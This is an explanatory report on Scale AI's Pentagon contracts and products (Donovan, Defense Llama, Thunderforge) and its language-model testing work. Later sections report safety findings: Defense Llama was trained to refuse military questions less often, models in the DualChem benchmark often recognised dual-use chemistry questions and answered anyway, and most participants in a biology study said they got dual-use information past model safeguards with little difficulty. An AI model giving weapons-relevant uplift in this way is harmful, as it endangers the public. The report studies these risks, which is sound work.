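# Scale AI's defense and government business and its leaders

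## What Scale sells to the government and how the contracts pay

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that prepares data for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems and builds AI software for businesses and governments. It started in 2016, and its early work was labelling data for self-driving cars. It then supplied the makers of generative AI models, and more recently it has moved into software and services. Jason Droege, then its interim chief executive, described this history in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). The company registered as a federal contractor in January 2020, according to *Scale Ai* on HigherGov, a commercial database that republishes US procurement records. Its first contract with the US Defense Department (the Pentagon) followed that September. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025.

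Data labelling means paying people to mark up raw material so that a model can learn from it. To train a system that finds aircraft in satellite photographs, for example, annotators outline each aircraft in thousands of images and name its type. Training adjusts the model until its answers match theirs, and it can then search images that nobody has marked. Developers also hold back some labelled images from training to measure the model's errors. For language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write answers to requests, people judge the answers instead. Demand for this second kind of labelling pushed Scale's annualized revenue from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023, Jeans and Cai reported in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok* (Forbes, early 2024).

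Scale sells the military labelled data, AI software and short engineering projects. Kathryn Harris, the company's head of defense, described the range in a company announcement, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026). The Data Engine is a platform for building and testing computer vision models. It comes with labelled data from Scale's centre in St. Louis, where annotators work on radar and infrared images, among other material. The GenAI Platform lets government programmers adapt, test and run generative models on classified networks. Donovan is software for asking questions about documents and running AI agents, which are language models set up to use tools and carry out several steps. In "engineering capability development sprints", Scale's engineers deliver specified data work or software. Scale offers all of this on the Pentagon's unclassified, secret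 and top secret networks.

Two Pentagon offices matter most to this business. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promotes AI across the Defense Department and buys it for other parts of the department. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys prototypes from commercial technology companies and runs Thunderforge, a military planning project that Scale works on. The offices do much of this buying through other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are contracts outside the usual federal purchasing rules. Congress meant them to attract companies that do not normally sell to the military. An OTA can fund a prototype first and production later.

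Scale went through both stages, working for CDAO under a series of prototype agreements for two and a half years before signing a production agreement in September 2025, according to *From Prototype to Production* (Harris, 2025). Some prototype agreements were small. Federal Compass' *PROJECT ASCEND PROTOTYPE OTHER TRANSACTION AUTHORITY (OTA)* records about $1 million committed to Scale since November 2024 and a ceiling of $1.3 million. Govly, a second procurement database, lists $1.3 million as the award and $2.1 million as the ceiling for the same agreement, so it is unclear which figure is the actual ceiling.

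### The Project Maven labelling contract

The 2020 contract came from the Army Research Laboratory. It had a fixed price of $90.9 million, ran to June 2024 and covered research into annotated datasets for machine learning. The Army received one bid and committed $16.5 million at signing (Edwards, 2020).

The Army's public description does not mention Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage and other imagery. But Jeans and Cai identified Scale's first Pentagon contract as labelling work for Maven, worth around $100 million over four years. That is almost certainly the Army contract, because the date, length and value all match.

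Several people familiar with the matter told Jeans and Cai that the Pentagon needed a new labelling supplier and had asked Scale to apply, which may explain the single bid. One said that the government "teed that contract up for Scale". A Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the negotiations but said the department follows its purchasing regulations. John Brennan, then head of Scale's public sector business, declined to comment on Maven, citing clauses that restrict publicity about some contracts.

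Scale earned nearly everything this contract could pay. Jeans and Cai put the payments at close to $80 million by early 2024. The final entry, in HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, is $105.6 million obligated out of a potential $110.2 million, the Army having added to the original price along the way. (An obligation is a binding commitment of funds. The cash normally follows as the contractor delivers.)

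Maven brought in most of Scale's federal revenue in 2023, according to three of the reporters' sources. Scale's federal contracts, excluding any secret ones, generated a total of $90 million between 2020 and the third quarter of 2023. That averages about $24 million a year, or roughly 3% of the company's annualized revenue in late 2023. The comparison is crude because federal revenue was also rising. Brennan said it had grown 160% since 2021 and that Scale had 20 active government contracts.

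The Army extended the contract by eleven weeks, and it ended on 14 September 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, had taken over Maven in 2022, as Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* explains. Sixteen days after Scale's contract ended, NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, which would serve Maven and other programmes. Sequoia was NGA's largest labelling contract so far, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years.

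Scale bid for Sequoia and lost to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020. NGA's *Contract Announcements* listed the winner on 25 September 2025, but the result became widely known only in November, after a government shutdown, when Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported it. Enabled Intelligence had just over 130 employees, most of them neurodivergent, and its chief executive credited them for the company's accuracy.

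In Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*, Scale responded that it was proud of its four years on the programme and that its public sector momentum was "accelerating independent of a single award". It also pointed to its new Pentagon and Army contracts. Sequoia is broader than the old Army contract because it also serves other NGA programmes and other intelligence agencies, but it absorbed the labelling work that Scale's federal revenue had depended on.

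### The $249 million award

In January 2022 Scale announced a $249 million award to develop tools for testing AI and to supply its "end-to-end AI solution" to the Pentagon. The trade press also attributed the sum to Scale, as in GovCon Wire's headline "Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA".

A blanket purchase agreement (BPA) is much like an approved supplier list. It fixes terms in advance, and the government spends money only when an office places an order with one of the suppliers. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), whose work CDAO later absorbed, announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large, each with a ceiling of up to $15 million. Split equally among the 79 vendors, $249 million would be about $3.2 million each.

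Scale had received nothing under the agreement by early 2024, according to procurement records and two company insiders whom Jeans and Cai interviewed. The reporters called the company's announcement misleading because it left out the other vendors, about 70 by their count. Brennan replied only that Scale had several ongoing contracts under several contract vehicles. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, last updated in April 2025, still listed $0 in orders to Scale. Pentagon offices can place orders until January 2027.

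### The Army and CDAO agreements of 2025

Two agreements followed within a month of each other in 2025. In August the Army Research Laboratory, the customer from 2020, chose Scale from among 11 bidders for a five-year research contract with a ceiling of $99.5 million. It covers data, models, software tools and engineering sprints, according to the award notice in HigherGov's *Tradewinds Army Research Laboratory (ARL) Artificial Intelligence Support* (2025). Scale AI (2025) announced it as "a $99 million contract". The Army said in its announcement that it would set the funding with each order. By January 2026, 8% of the way through the five years, the Army had obligated $2.3 million, or 2% of the ceiling, according to HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011*. The orders placed by then could grow to $4.5 million if the Army exercised every option.

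The production OTA with CDAO, which put Scale's newer software on top secret networks, came in September 2025 with a five-year term and a $100 million ceiling. Its first project was a $40.7 million commitment for AI-ready data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). In an extract in Briefly's *DoD taps Scale AI for Top Secret nets in $100M-cap deal*, The Register reports that the company said the money would pay for data labelling, which is Scale's oldest service.

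On 6 May 2026 Scale announced that CDAO had raised the ceiling to $500 million. Harris wrote that demand across the department had exceeded the original limit. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, said a little more cautiously that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the first agreement. Harris named customers in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, in defense agencies and in the defense secretary's office, but gave no total for the money they had committed. The increase fit Pentagon policy. OODA Loop notes that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo on adopting more AI tools and removing what he called bureaucratic barriers to them.

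### How an order under the OTA works

Under the process Harris describes, a Marine Corps office that wanted a large set of drone images labelled would first send its money to the central contracting authority that administers the agreement. It would then open a project agreement, a short contract for this one job, which can cover any Scale product or service. CDAO negotiated the prices in advance, with discounts for volume, and pays part of the bill. The office does not invite other companies to bid, and Scale can start work once the project agreement is in place.

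This saves a lot of time. *Scale AI awarded a new OTA, by the Department of Defense*, published by Tradewinds, the online marketplace where the Pentagon found the offer, reports that Scale finalized an earlier prototype agreement with CDAO, also for labelling, in less than three weeks. NGA took 360 days from its call for bids to the Sequoia award. Sequoia was a far larger purchase, so the comparison overstates the time saved, but nearly a year is a long wait for a unit that wants a dataset.

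That year of competition also ended with a different supplier. Under the CDAO agreement, a company like Enabled Intelligence cannot bid for an individual project, so the office placing the order has no rival offer to compare with Scale's. CDAO's co-funding also gives Scale a price advantage. If CDAO paid a fifth of the price of a Scale project and nothing towards a competitor's, the competitor would have to charge a fifth less than Scale to cost the office the same. Harris does not say what share CDAO actually pays.

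Under ordinary purchasing rules, an agency that wants to skip the bidding must justify its choice. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, pointed out that a memo ordering agencies to find uses for software from Palantir, a data analysis company, did not mention the required justifications. An office that orders from Scale through CDAO starts no new procurement, so it apparently doesn't have to write a justification.

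The arrangement still makes some sense, because one office bargaining for the whole department should get better prices than dozens of small offices bargaining alone. Harris says the agreed prices are "substantially more favorable", but she is the seller, and her announcement includes no price list.

### Ceilings against money

The table shows each agreement's ceiling and the money the government is known to have committed to Scale under it. The CDAO agreement appears twice, before and after the increase.

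| Agreement | Ceiling | Known commitment to Scale | Share of ceiling | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army labelling contract, 2020 (Project Maven) | $110.2 million | $105.6 million | 96% | October 2024 |
| Testing agreement shared by 79 vendors, 2022 | $249 million | $0 | 0% | April 2025 |
| Army research contract, 2025 | $99.5 million | $2.3 million | 2% | January 2026 |
| CDAO production OTA, first ceiling | $100 million | $40.7 million | 41% | September 2025 |
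| CDAO production OTA, raised ceiling | $500 million | at least $40.7 million | at least 8% | May 2026 |

The four agreements total about $959 million, counting the CDAO agreement once at its higher ceiling. Known commitments total $149 million, including $106 million from the Maven contract, which has ended.

CDAO raised the most that Pentagon offices may spend with Scale under the agreement to $500 million, but this did not commit them to spending that much. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) reported the change as an increase in the ceiling, while Bloomberg Government less exactly called the enlarged agreement "a $500 million contract". By May 2026, offices had probably committed well over $40.7 million, since both Harris and Tadross described the first $100 million as too small. Even if offices had signed project agreements for that entire $100 million,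 they would have used only 20% of the new ceiling. To use all of it within the original five years, they would have to spend an average of $100 million a year, nearly four times the annual rate of the Maven contract.

A contract with a high ceiling can still produce revenue, as the 2020 contract did. The Army used it to buy a defined stream of work for one programme and put down 18% of the price on the first day. The later agreements allow offices to place orders, so their value depends on how many offices use them.

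Public records of current spending have gaps. BidsFactory's *SCALE AI, INC*, a page that draws on the government's contract portal, lists a $32.2 million award to Scale for AI agents for the Survivable Airborne Operations Center, a programme to build a flying command post. The listing does not show how much of this the Pentagon has committed or whether the work falls under the CDAO agreement. If the work does, adding the award to the table would count the same money twice.

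Scale's government business is also small compared with that of the largest suppliers. Palantir's agreement with the Army has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, twenty times the CDAO figure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy*. In September 2025, Droege put the revenue of Scale's applications business, which sells software to companies and governments, at $200 million to $300 million and called the older data business "very, very large". By July 2026, the applications business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* (2026). Neither account separates government customers from commercial ones.

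## Donovan and Thunderforge: how the software works and how it has performed

Scale launched Donovan in May 2023, and Pentagon offices can now order it through the CDAO agreement. For Thunderforge, a newer project, Scale builds agents that help military headquarters write and test war plans. Both connect language models to military data. Donovan mostly finds and summarizes information, while Thunderforge should also help staff decide what to do with it.

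### How Donovan answers a question

Donovan and several competing products use a technique called retrieval. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains it with the example of an analyst covering Iraq who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. A commercial language model cannot answer the question by itself because it was not trained on this week's classified ship reports. Retrieval software finds those reports and gives them to the model along with the question.

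The office first loads its documents into Donovan by uploading them or connecting the software to a cloud store or database. Systems of this kind usually turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the analyst types a question, the software converts it into numbers too and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest. This way, it can find a report that mentions only "destroyers" when the analyst asks about "warships".

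Scale AI's current product page, *Donovan*, shows the remaining steps. A second program, called a reranker, compares these passages with the question more carefully and filters out weak matches. The rest go to a language model with the question and standing instructions. In Scale's example, the instructions tell the model to act as a military intelligence analyst and always cite its sources. The model writes an answer, and the analyst can follow the citations back to the reports.

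Citations make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. If the search misses a report about a fourth ship, the model may answer "three" and cite three genuine reports. Customers can choose between models and compare how often each one's answers contain made-up information. On Scale's sample screen, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has a hallucination rate of 0.14, against 0.24 for a smaller model based on Google's Gemma. Scale does not explain where these figures come from, so they may be only illustrative.

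When a question can't be answered from documents alone, a Donovan agent can query a database or call another program and use the result in its next step. If the analyst asked which ports could refuel the ships this week, an agent might look up the ships' positions, check fuel stocks at nearby ports and write the answer. Staff can build an agent without writing code by choosing its data, model and instructions. Scale also supplies ready-made agents, including one that analyses GDELT, a database of world events, and one that extracts addresses from intelligence reports.

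### Why retrieval keeps secrets out of training

A model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on. This is a serious problem for intelligence agencies, which let people read only the secrets they need for their work. If an agency trained one model on all its files, an Iraq analyst might be able to extract the names of covert sources in Asia. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the data company Unstructured, told German.

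Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. The documents stay in a secure library, and the model reads only the passages the software retrieves for each question. An analyst with access only to the Iraq library gets nothing from the China library, because the software does not search it and the model was not trained on its contents. Operators often set these systems to delete the questions and answers at the end of each session.

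Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, does not have this protection. Scale offers it as a service. In its 2023 launch announcement, republished by Intelligence Community News as *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*, the company said Donovan used human feedback to "continuously fine-tune the technology". If that feedback included classified answers, some of their contents could end up in the model's parameters, and the customer would then have to guard the model as closely as the documents.

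The model also has to run inside the secure network, because sending a classified passage to an outside server would leak it. Donovan runs in government clouds approved for sensitive unclassified data, on classified networks and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. On an older version of the *Donovan* product page, Scale lists SIPR, the Pentagon's network for secret information, and promises that data never leaves the classified network that stores it.

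### Defense Llama

Commercial developers train their models to refuse many questions about violence, which caused problems for military users. Dan Tadross of Scale told DefenseScoop that an officer planning an exercise might get the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" and would then "slam the laptop closed" (*Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, 2024).

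In November 2024, Scale introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 available only inside Donovan. Scale fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. It also used human feedback to change the model's tone, drawing on intelligence agencies' existing style guides. In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, another model refused to describe Iran's tactics against coalition forces, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs in response. Tadross said that some combatant commands already had users, but he would not name the units or networks.

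Scale advertised Defense Llama on its website with an exchange in which it advised a user on which weapon to choose for an airstrike. The Intercept (2024) showed the exchange to military targeting and munitions experts, who all judged the answer useless. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said it "completely fails". N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research company, found factual errors that a non-specialist would be less likely to question. He and others also objected to the user's question, which left out most of what a planner would need to know about the target.

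Heather Horniak, a Scale spokesperson, replied that the image was only meant to show that a customized model can respond to military questions. She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the output of a deployed model. Scale then added the caption "for demo purposes only".

Horniak is right that one advertisement is not enough to judge the product. But the experts' objection to the question also applies to the model's design, because Scale trained Defense Llama to refuse less often. A model that answers more questions will also answer more bad ones unless its developers train it to challenge them. When DefenseScoop saw a similar airstrike question in a live demonstration, the model did list several factors that a planner should consider, but neither example shows how often it is right.

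### The disputes over Donovan's first year

Scale announced in May 2023 that it was deploying Donovan for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, and called it the first large language model on a classified government network. The corps would use Donovan for tasks such as following friendly and enemy operations, and would feed it more than 100,000 pages of orders and reports. Scale also said Donovan could shorten the air tasking cycle, the process of assigning aircraft to missions, from three days to hours.

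Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps' fire support coordinator, praised the partnership in the same announcement. Several people familiar with the matter told Jeans and Cai that O'Callaghan afterward told Scale executives the company had overstated the work. They said Scale had no access to the corps' air tasking orders at the time, and that nobody had approved Donovan for critical use cases. Brennan, replying for Scale, said the company stood by the announcement and that he could not comment on contractual agreements.

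O'Callaghan's quote in the announcement fits his reported complaint. He spoke of using the software in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises, which is a more modest use than Scale described. Scale's air tasking claim was a forecast, since it wrote that Donovan "can" shorten the cycle. If Scale lacked the orders, it could not have tested that forecast on the corps' own work.

The second complaint came months later from General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East. After a live demonstration, he told Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, that Donovan was not ready for production, according to two people familiar with the matter. Brennan said Kurilla "did not say ...". Wang said more than 80 government organizations were using Donovan.

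Scale did not tell the reporters whether those 80 organizations included any that had only signed up for a free trial. Two sources said trials and pilots made up most of Donovan's use in late 2023 and that Scale was struggling to turn them into full contracts. One contract can serve several organizations, but Scale had only 20 active government contracts of any kind, so many of the 80 were probably not paying customers.

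Both officers' complaints reached the public through unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to questions about them. The complaints also describe Donovan in its first year. The CDAO agreement suggests Scale has found more buyers since then, but it doesn't show how well Donovan works now, because offices can also use money under the agreement for data labelling.

### What Thunderforge automates

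Staff officers at a headquarters do a lot of clerical work to plan a large military operation. They need to know which units are ready, where the targets are, how much weight a bridge can carry and how much ammunition is in stock. Much of this information sits in old computer systems that do not work together, and collecting it can take hundreds of hours, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*. The officers then draft several courses of action, compare them and write the orders.

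In August 2024, DIU asked companies for software to speed this up, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that DIU wanted tools to summarize large amounts of information, find patterns in it, draft plans and orders, and wargame the options. DIU awarded Scale the prototype contract in March 2025 and did not disclose its value. The first users would be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command.

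Scale leads the project and supplies the agents, and Microsoft provides language models. Anduril, a defense technology company, connects Scale's language model software to the modelling and simulation tools in its Lattice platform (Scale AI, *Introducing Thunderforge*, 2025).

For example, a headquarters might have to move a brigade to an allied country. AI agents would collect the brigade's equipment list, the shipping schedules and the capacity of the ports. A language model would then draft two options, perhaps moving everything slowly by sea or flying quickly without the heavy vehicles. Other agents would check each draft for weaknesses, and a logistics agent might find that the chosen port could not unload the vehicles in time. The software would then simulate both options against an enemy response and list the advantages and risks of each for the planners.

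Thunderforge includes simulation partly because language models write convincing nonsense. Bryce Goodman, who led the project for DIU, gave IEEE Spectrum the example of a plan that sends a warship through Australia. (beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* excerpts the article.) A simulator with a map would catch that mistake, but not a wrong assumption about how the enemy will react if the simulation is built on the same assumption.

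Large-scale simulation was still a goal in early 2026. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight. The longer white paper that accompanied their article, also from Scale AI, describes "fully developed" systems running millions.

### What "human oversight" means

Scale promised in its Thunderforge announcement that its agents would work "always under human oversight", but did not define the phrase. In its request for proposals, DIU asked for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment". A month before the award, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led Indo-Pacific Command, said AI was "not a replacement for human decisions", according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*. None of these statements specifies which outputs an officer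 must check or what the officer must see before approving a plan.

Tadross told IEEE Spectrum that planners should move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". In most discussions of military AI, a person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. Tadross and Jonker describe being in the loop as manually reviewing every piece of data, which they call "a fatal bottleneck". They say people on the loop keep control by setting the aims and directing the software's logic.

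That argument is fair for routine data, which no commander reads in full. It is weaker for the choice of plans. A commander who picks one of three options makes a real decision, but the agents may have discarded a better fourth option because of a bad assumption. To catch this, someone on the staff would have to review the rejected options too, which would use up some of the time the software saved.

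### Pacific Sentry and the evidence so far

Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy. The exercise helps certify the command's units as ready for combat. Staff used other AI tools in the first half, in April. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said staff would add Thunderforge in the second half to simulate and assess courses of action, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

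IEEE Spectrum reported that the command tested some of Thunderforge's features in a tabletop exercise that June. The exercise was probably Pacific Sentry, because the dates fit. The magazine described the project as in its early stages and did not say whether the software had improved the plans.

In autumn 2026, Scale AI ran an advertisement on Defense One, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, for an eBook that promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that a "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results of equal or higher quality. *Media Monitor* credits Breaking Defense for this but also describes the same eBook, so it is probably repeating Scale's claim rather than confirming it.

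A test with control groups is better evidence than a demonstration. But mission analysis is only one stage of planning, in which staff work out what the task requires before drafting options. If that stage took a quarter of the total time, shortening it by 36% would shorten the whole process by 9%. *Media Monitor* does not name the research organization or give the number of teams, and it is unclear whether the teams used Thunderforge itself.

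An article in Military Strategy Magazine refers to recent experiments at the US Army War College and argues that language models may not yet be suitable for planning whole campaigns. It criticizes staff software based "solely" on language models. Thunderforge also uses simulations, which partly answer that objection if they work as planned.

Paul Damchik, a senior adviser on Army intelligence, made a similar distinction in November 2026. He said AI had "earned its place" in recognizing targets and could speed up research, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Mitchell (2026) reported his remarks, which were not about Scale, in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*. By his reasoning, Donovan's document search is a sensible use of AI, but software that draws its own conclusions from the documents would be much harder to trust.

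Thunderforge's official status in 2026 is unclear. In a July discussion paper for NATO, Scale AI described its agentic systems as "piloted today" in the Pentagon, which suggests they had not yet become a permanent programme.

### Competition in 2026

The Pentagon now has its own portal for commercial chatbots, GenAI.mil, which it launched in December 2025. By May 2026 the portal had more than 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents, according to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to Congress as head of CDAO. Users build the agents with a tool called Agent Factory, and Donovan has a tool with the same name and purpose. (The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its programmes continue, as Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports.)

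GenAI.mil probably still handles only unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August 2026, with approval for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon's AI website describes the portal as serving that level "and above", but this may be a plan rather than something the portal already does. An official told German in April that the department wanted AI tools at every classification level, but would not give a date. For now, Donovan's main advantage over the portal is that it can search classified documents, though products from Palantir and Ask Sage can too.

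The choice of models in Donovan became more useful in 2026, because software that can switch between suppliers makes a ban on one of them less disruptive. Indo-Pacific Command had relied heavily on Anthropic's model, Claude, until President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's tools. Stephenson said the command was already planning to become "model-neutral" and was now "just going faster", according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026).

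The strongest competitor for running operations is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command used Claude through Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. Stanley said the system had more than 50,000 users and would become a permanent programme across the department.

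Scale also has rivals in planning software. Special Operations Command has a planning prototype from Smack Technologies. CDAO is developing a simulation environment called Ender's Foundry and is working on agents with both of Thunderforge's first customers. Stanley did not mention Thunderforge, though this may only be because it belongs to DIU. He said CDAO had already helped make the Maven Smart System the main command and control tool at European Command's headquarters. Thunderforge will therefore have to work alongside a competitor's platform there.

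## How Scale tests language models for the government

A headquarters choosing between Donovan and its competitors needs to know how often each one gets an answer wrong, and Scale also helps the government measure that. CDAO hired the company in February 2024 to develop tests for language models, and a year later Scale signed a research agreement with the US government's AI testing centre.

### Why language models are hard to test

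Scoring an image classifier on labelled pictures held back from training is fairly simple. If the classifier identifies 930 of 1,000 aircraft correctly, its error rate is 7%.

A summary has no single correct answer to check it against, because two officers could summarize the same report very differently and both do it well. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating* adds that a model might give five broadly accurate answers, but differences in sentence structure could change what each one means.

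Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, describe further problems. A model can answer the same request differently each time, and its answers depend on how the tester words the request. One model may also translate, classify and summarize, and each task needs its own test. Buyers often know little about what they are testing. In one scenario, an agency buys small drones that use a language model to turn text messages into commands. The agency knows nothing about the model's training data and can test the drones only once before a large purchase.

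A buyer in that position can't rule out that the model was trained on a published test. A test written for the purpose and kept secret avoids this problem, and CDAO asked Scale for such tests.

### The 2024 Pentagon contract

The contract ran for one year, and Scale did not announce its value (Demarest, 2024). In its press release, Scale promised to write benchmarks for military uses, add them to its own testing platform and support CDAO's testing strategy. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers.

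Under the plan DefenseScoop described, Defense Department insiders would write realistic requests and good answers to them. Several layers of reviewers would check each pair until the answer was as good as one from a competent person in the military. The approved pairs would form a holdout dataset, which developers could not use for training.

Scale would then run existing models on the dataset and write a model card for each, a short document that records how well the model performed and which uses it suits. Officials wanted to automate much of this to quickly get a first assessment of every new model. They also wanted to eventually receive alerts when a model in use strayed from the subjects it had been tested on.

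Scale gave the example task of organizing the findings of after-action reports, in which units record what went well or badly. In an invented case, a sergeant picks a report on a night river crossing and lists five findings that a good summary should include, such as radio batteries failing in the cold. A reviewer thinks one finding is trivial, and a senior reviewer agrees and removes it. Model A's summary includes three of the remaining four findings and has no errors. Model B's includes all four but adds a soldier's injury that isn't in the report.

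If the testers count only findings, Model B scores 100% and Model A scores 75%, but Model B loses if they fail any summary that contains an invented fact. Suppose that over 200 reports Model A includes 80% of the findings and invents something in 2% of its summaries, while Model B includes 95% and invents something in 15%. Model A might then be listed on its card as approved for routine summaries, and Model B only for drafts that someone checks against the original. If staff later gave Model A intelligence reports to summarize, they should get an alert that nobody had tested it on those. The alert would not detect a mistake in an ordinary after-action summary.

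Scale and CDAO do not appear to have published any test set, model card or score from the contract. They have a good reason to keep the questions secret, since developers could train on them. But outsiders could examine the scoring method without seeing the questions.

CDAO has published testing guidelines, but it had been planning them without Scale. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the month of the award, already sets out a series of testing frameworks, technical explanations and guidebooks for particular uses.

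The guidelines still lacked an active repository of military benchmarks in December 2025, according to *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, who wrote it, had worked with Scale staff on a benchmark of their own, so they were more likely than most outsiders to know if one existed. If Scale did deliver test sets, CDAO was either keeping them to itself or not using them regularly.

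Jensen and Atalan also want the Pentagon to run uplift studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. Donovan and Thunderforge need this kind of test as well as a holdout dataset. A model can score well on summarizing reports and still save no time if an officer has to reread every report to check the summary.

### DualChem

In February 2025, Scale reached a research agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreement allowed model developers to volunteer for tests that Scale and the institute had designed together, according to CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Partners with Scale AI on AI Model Testing* (2025). The tests would cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and developers could choose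 whether to share their results with safety institutes in other countries.

The first benchmark appeared 20 months later and covered chemistry instead. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote them, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Many older safety tests use openly harmful requests, which a model can detect more easily.

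Scale tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average and that the best answered about 67% correctly. By comparison, participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks on their own and about 48% with a model's help.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that testers should ask what risk a model adds beyond the tools a person already has. A model that repeats a textbook's answer adds little, so accuracy alone does not show how dangerous a model is. Scale's comparison of people with and without a model comes closer to measuring the added risk, but Sehwag does not say whether the unaided participants could search the web. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, but people with chemistry degrees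 are not novices.

Scale's better evidence on novices comes from biology. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), a study with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than a control group. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that experts had taken. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

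Neither study shows that someone could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Errors also add up over a long procedure. If a model had a separate 67% chance of getting each of ten steps right, it would get all ten right only about 2% of the time. A person who could correct some of the errors would do better.

The models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and answered it anyway. Answering can be reasonable, because every question has a legitimate use and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. But Sehwag found only a weak connection between recognizing a risk and refusing to answer. The team had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them. The models' ratings of each risk's severity also matched the experts' poorly. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's judgement to stop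 the most dangerous answers.

### Tests of military and nuclear advice

Scale has also worked with CSIS to study how models advise governments in a crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Four of the seven authors worked at Scale.

The team used 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country rejects a border treaty because the disputed land has valuable resources, and the model must advise the country either to accept the border or to send in troops. They filled each scenario with different pairs of countries, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, which produced 66,473 questions. Each scenario had equal weight in the results, however many pairs it had.

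These questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures only what models tend to recommend. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. When the only choice was whether to use force, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro advised the United States and Britain to use it more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

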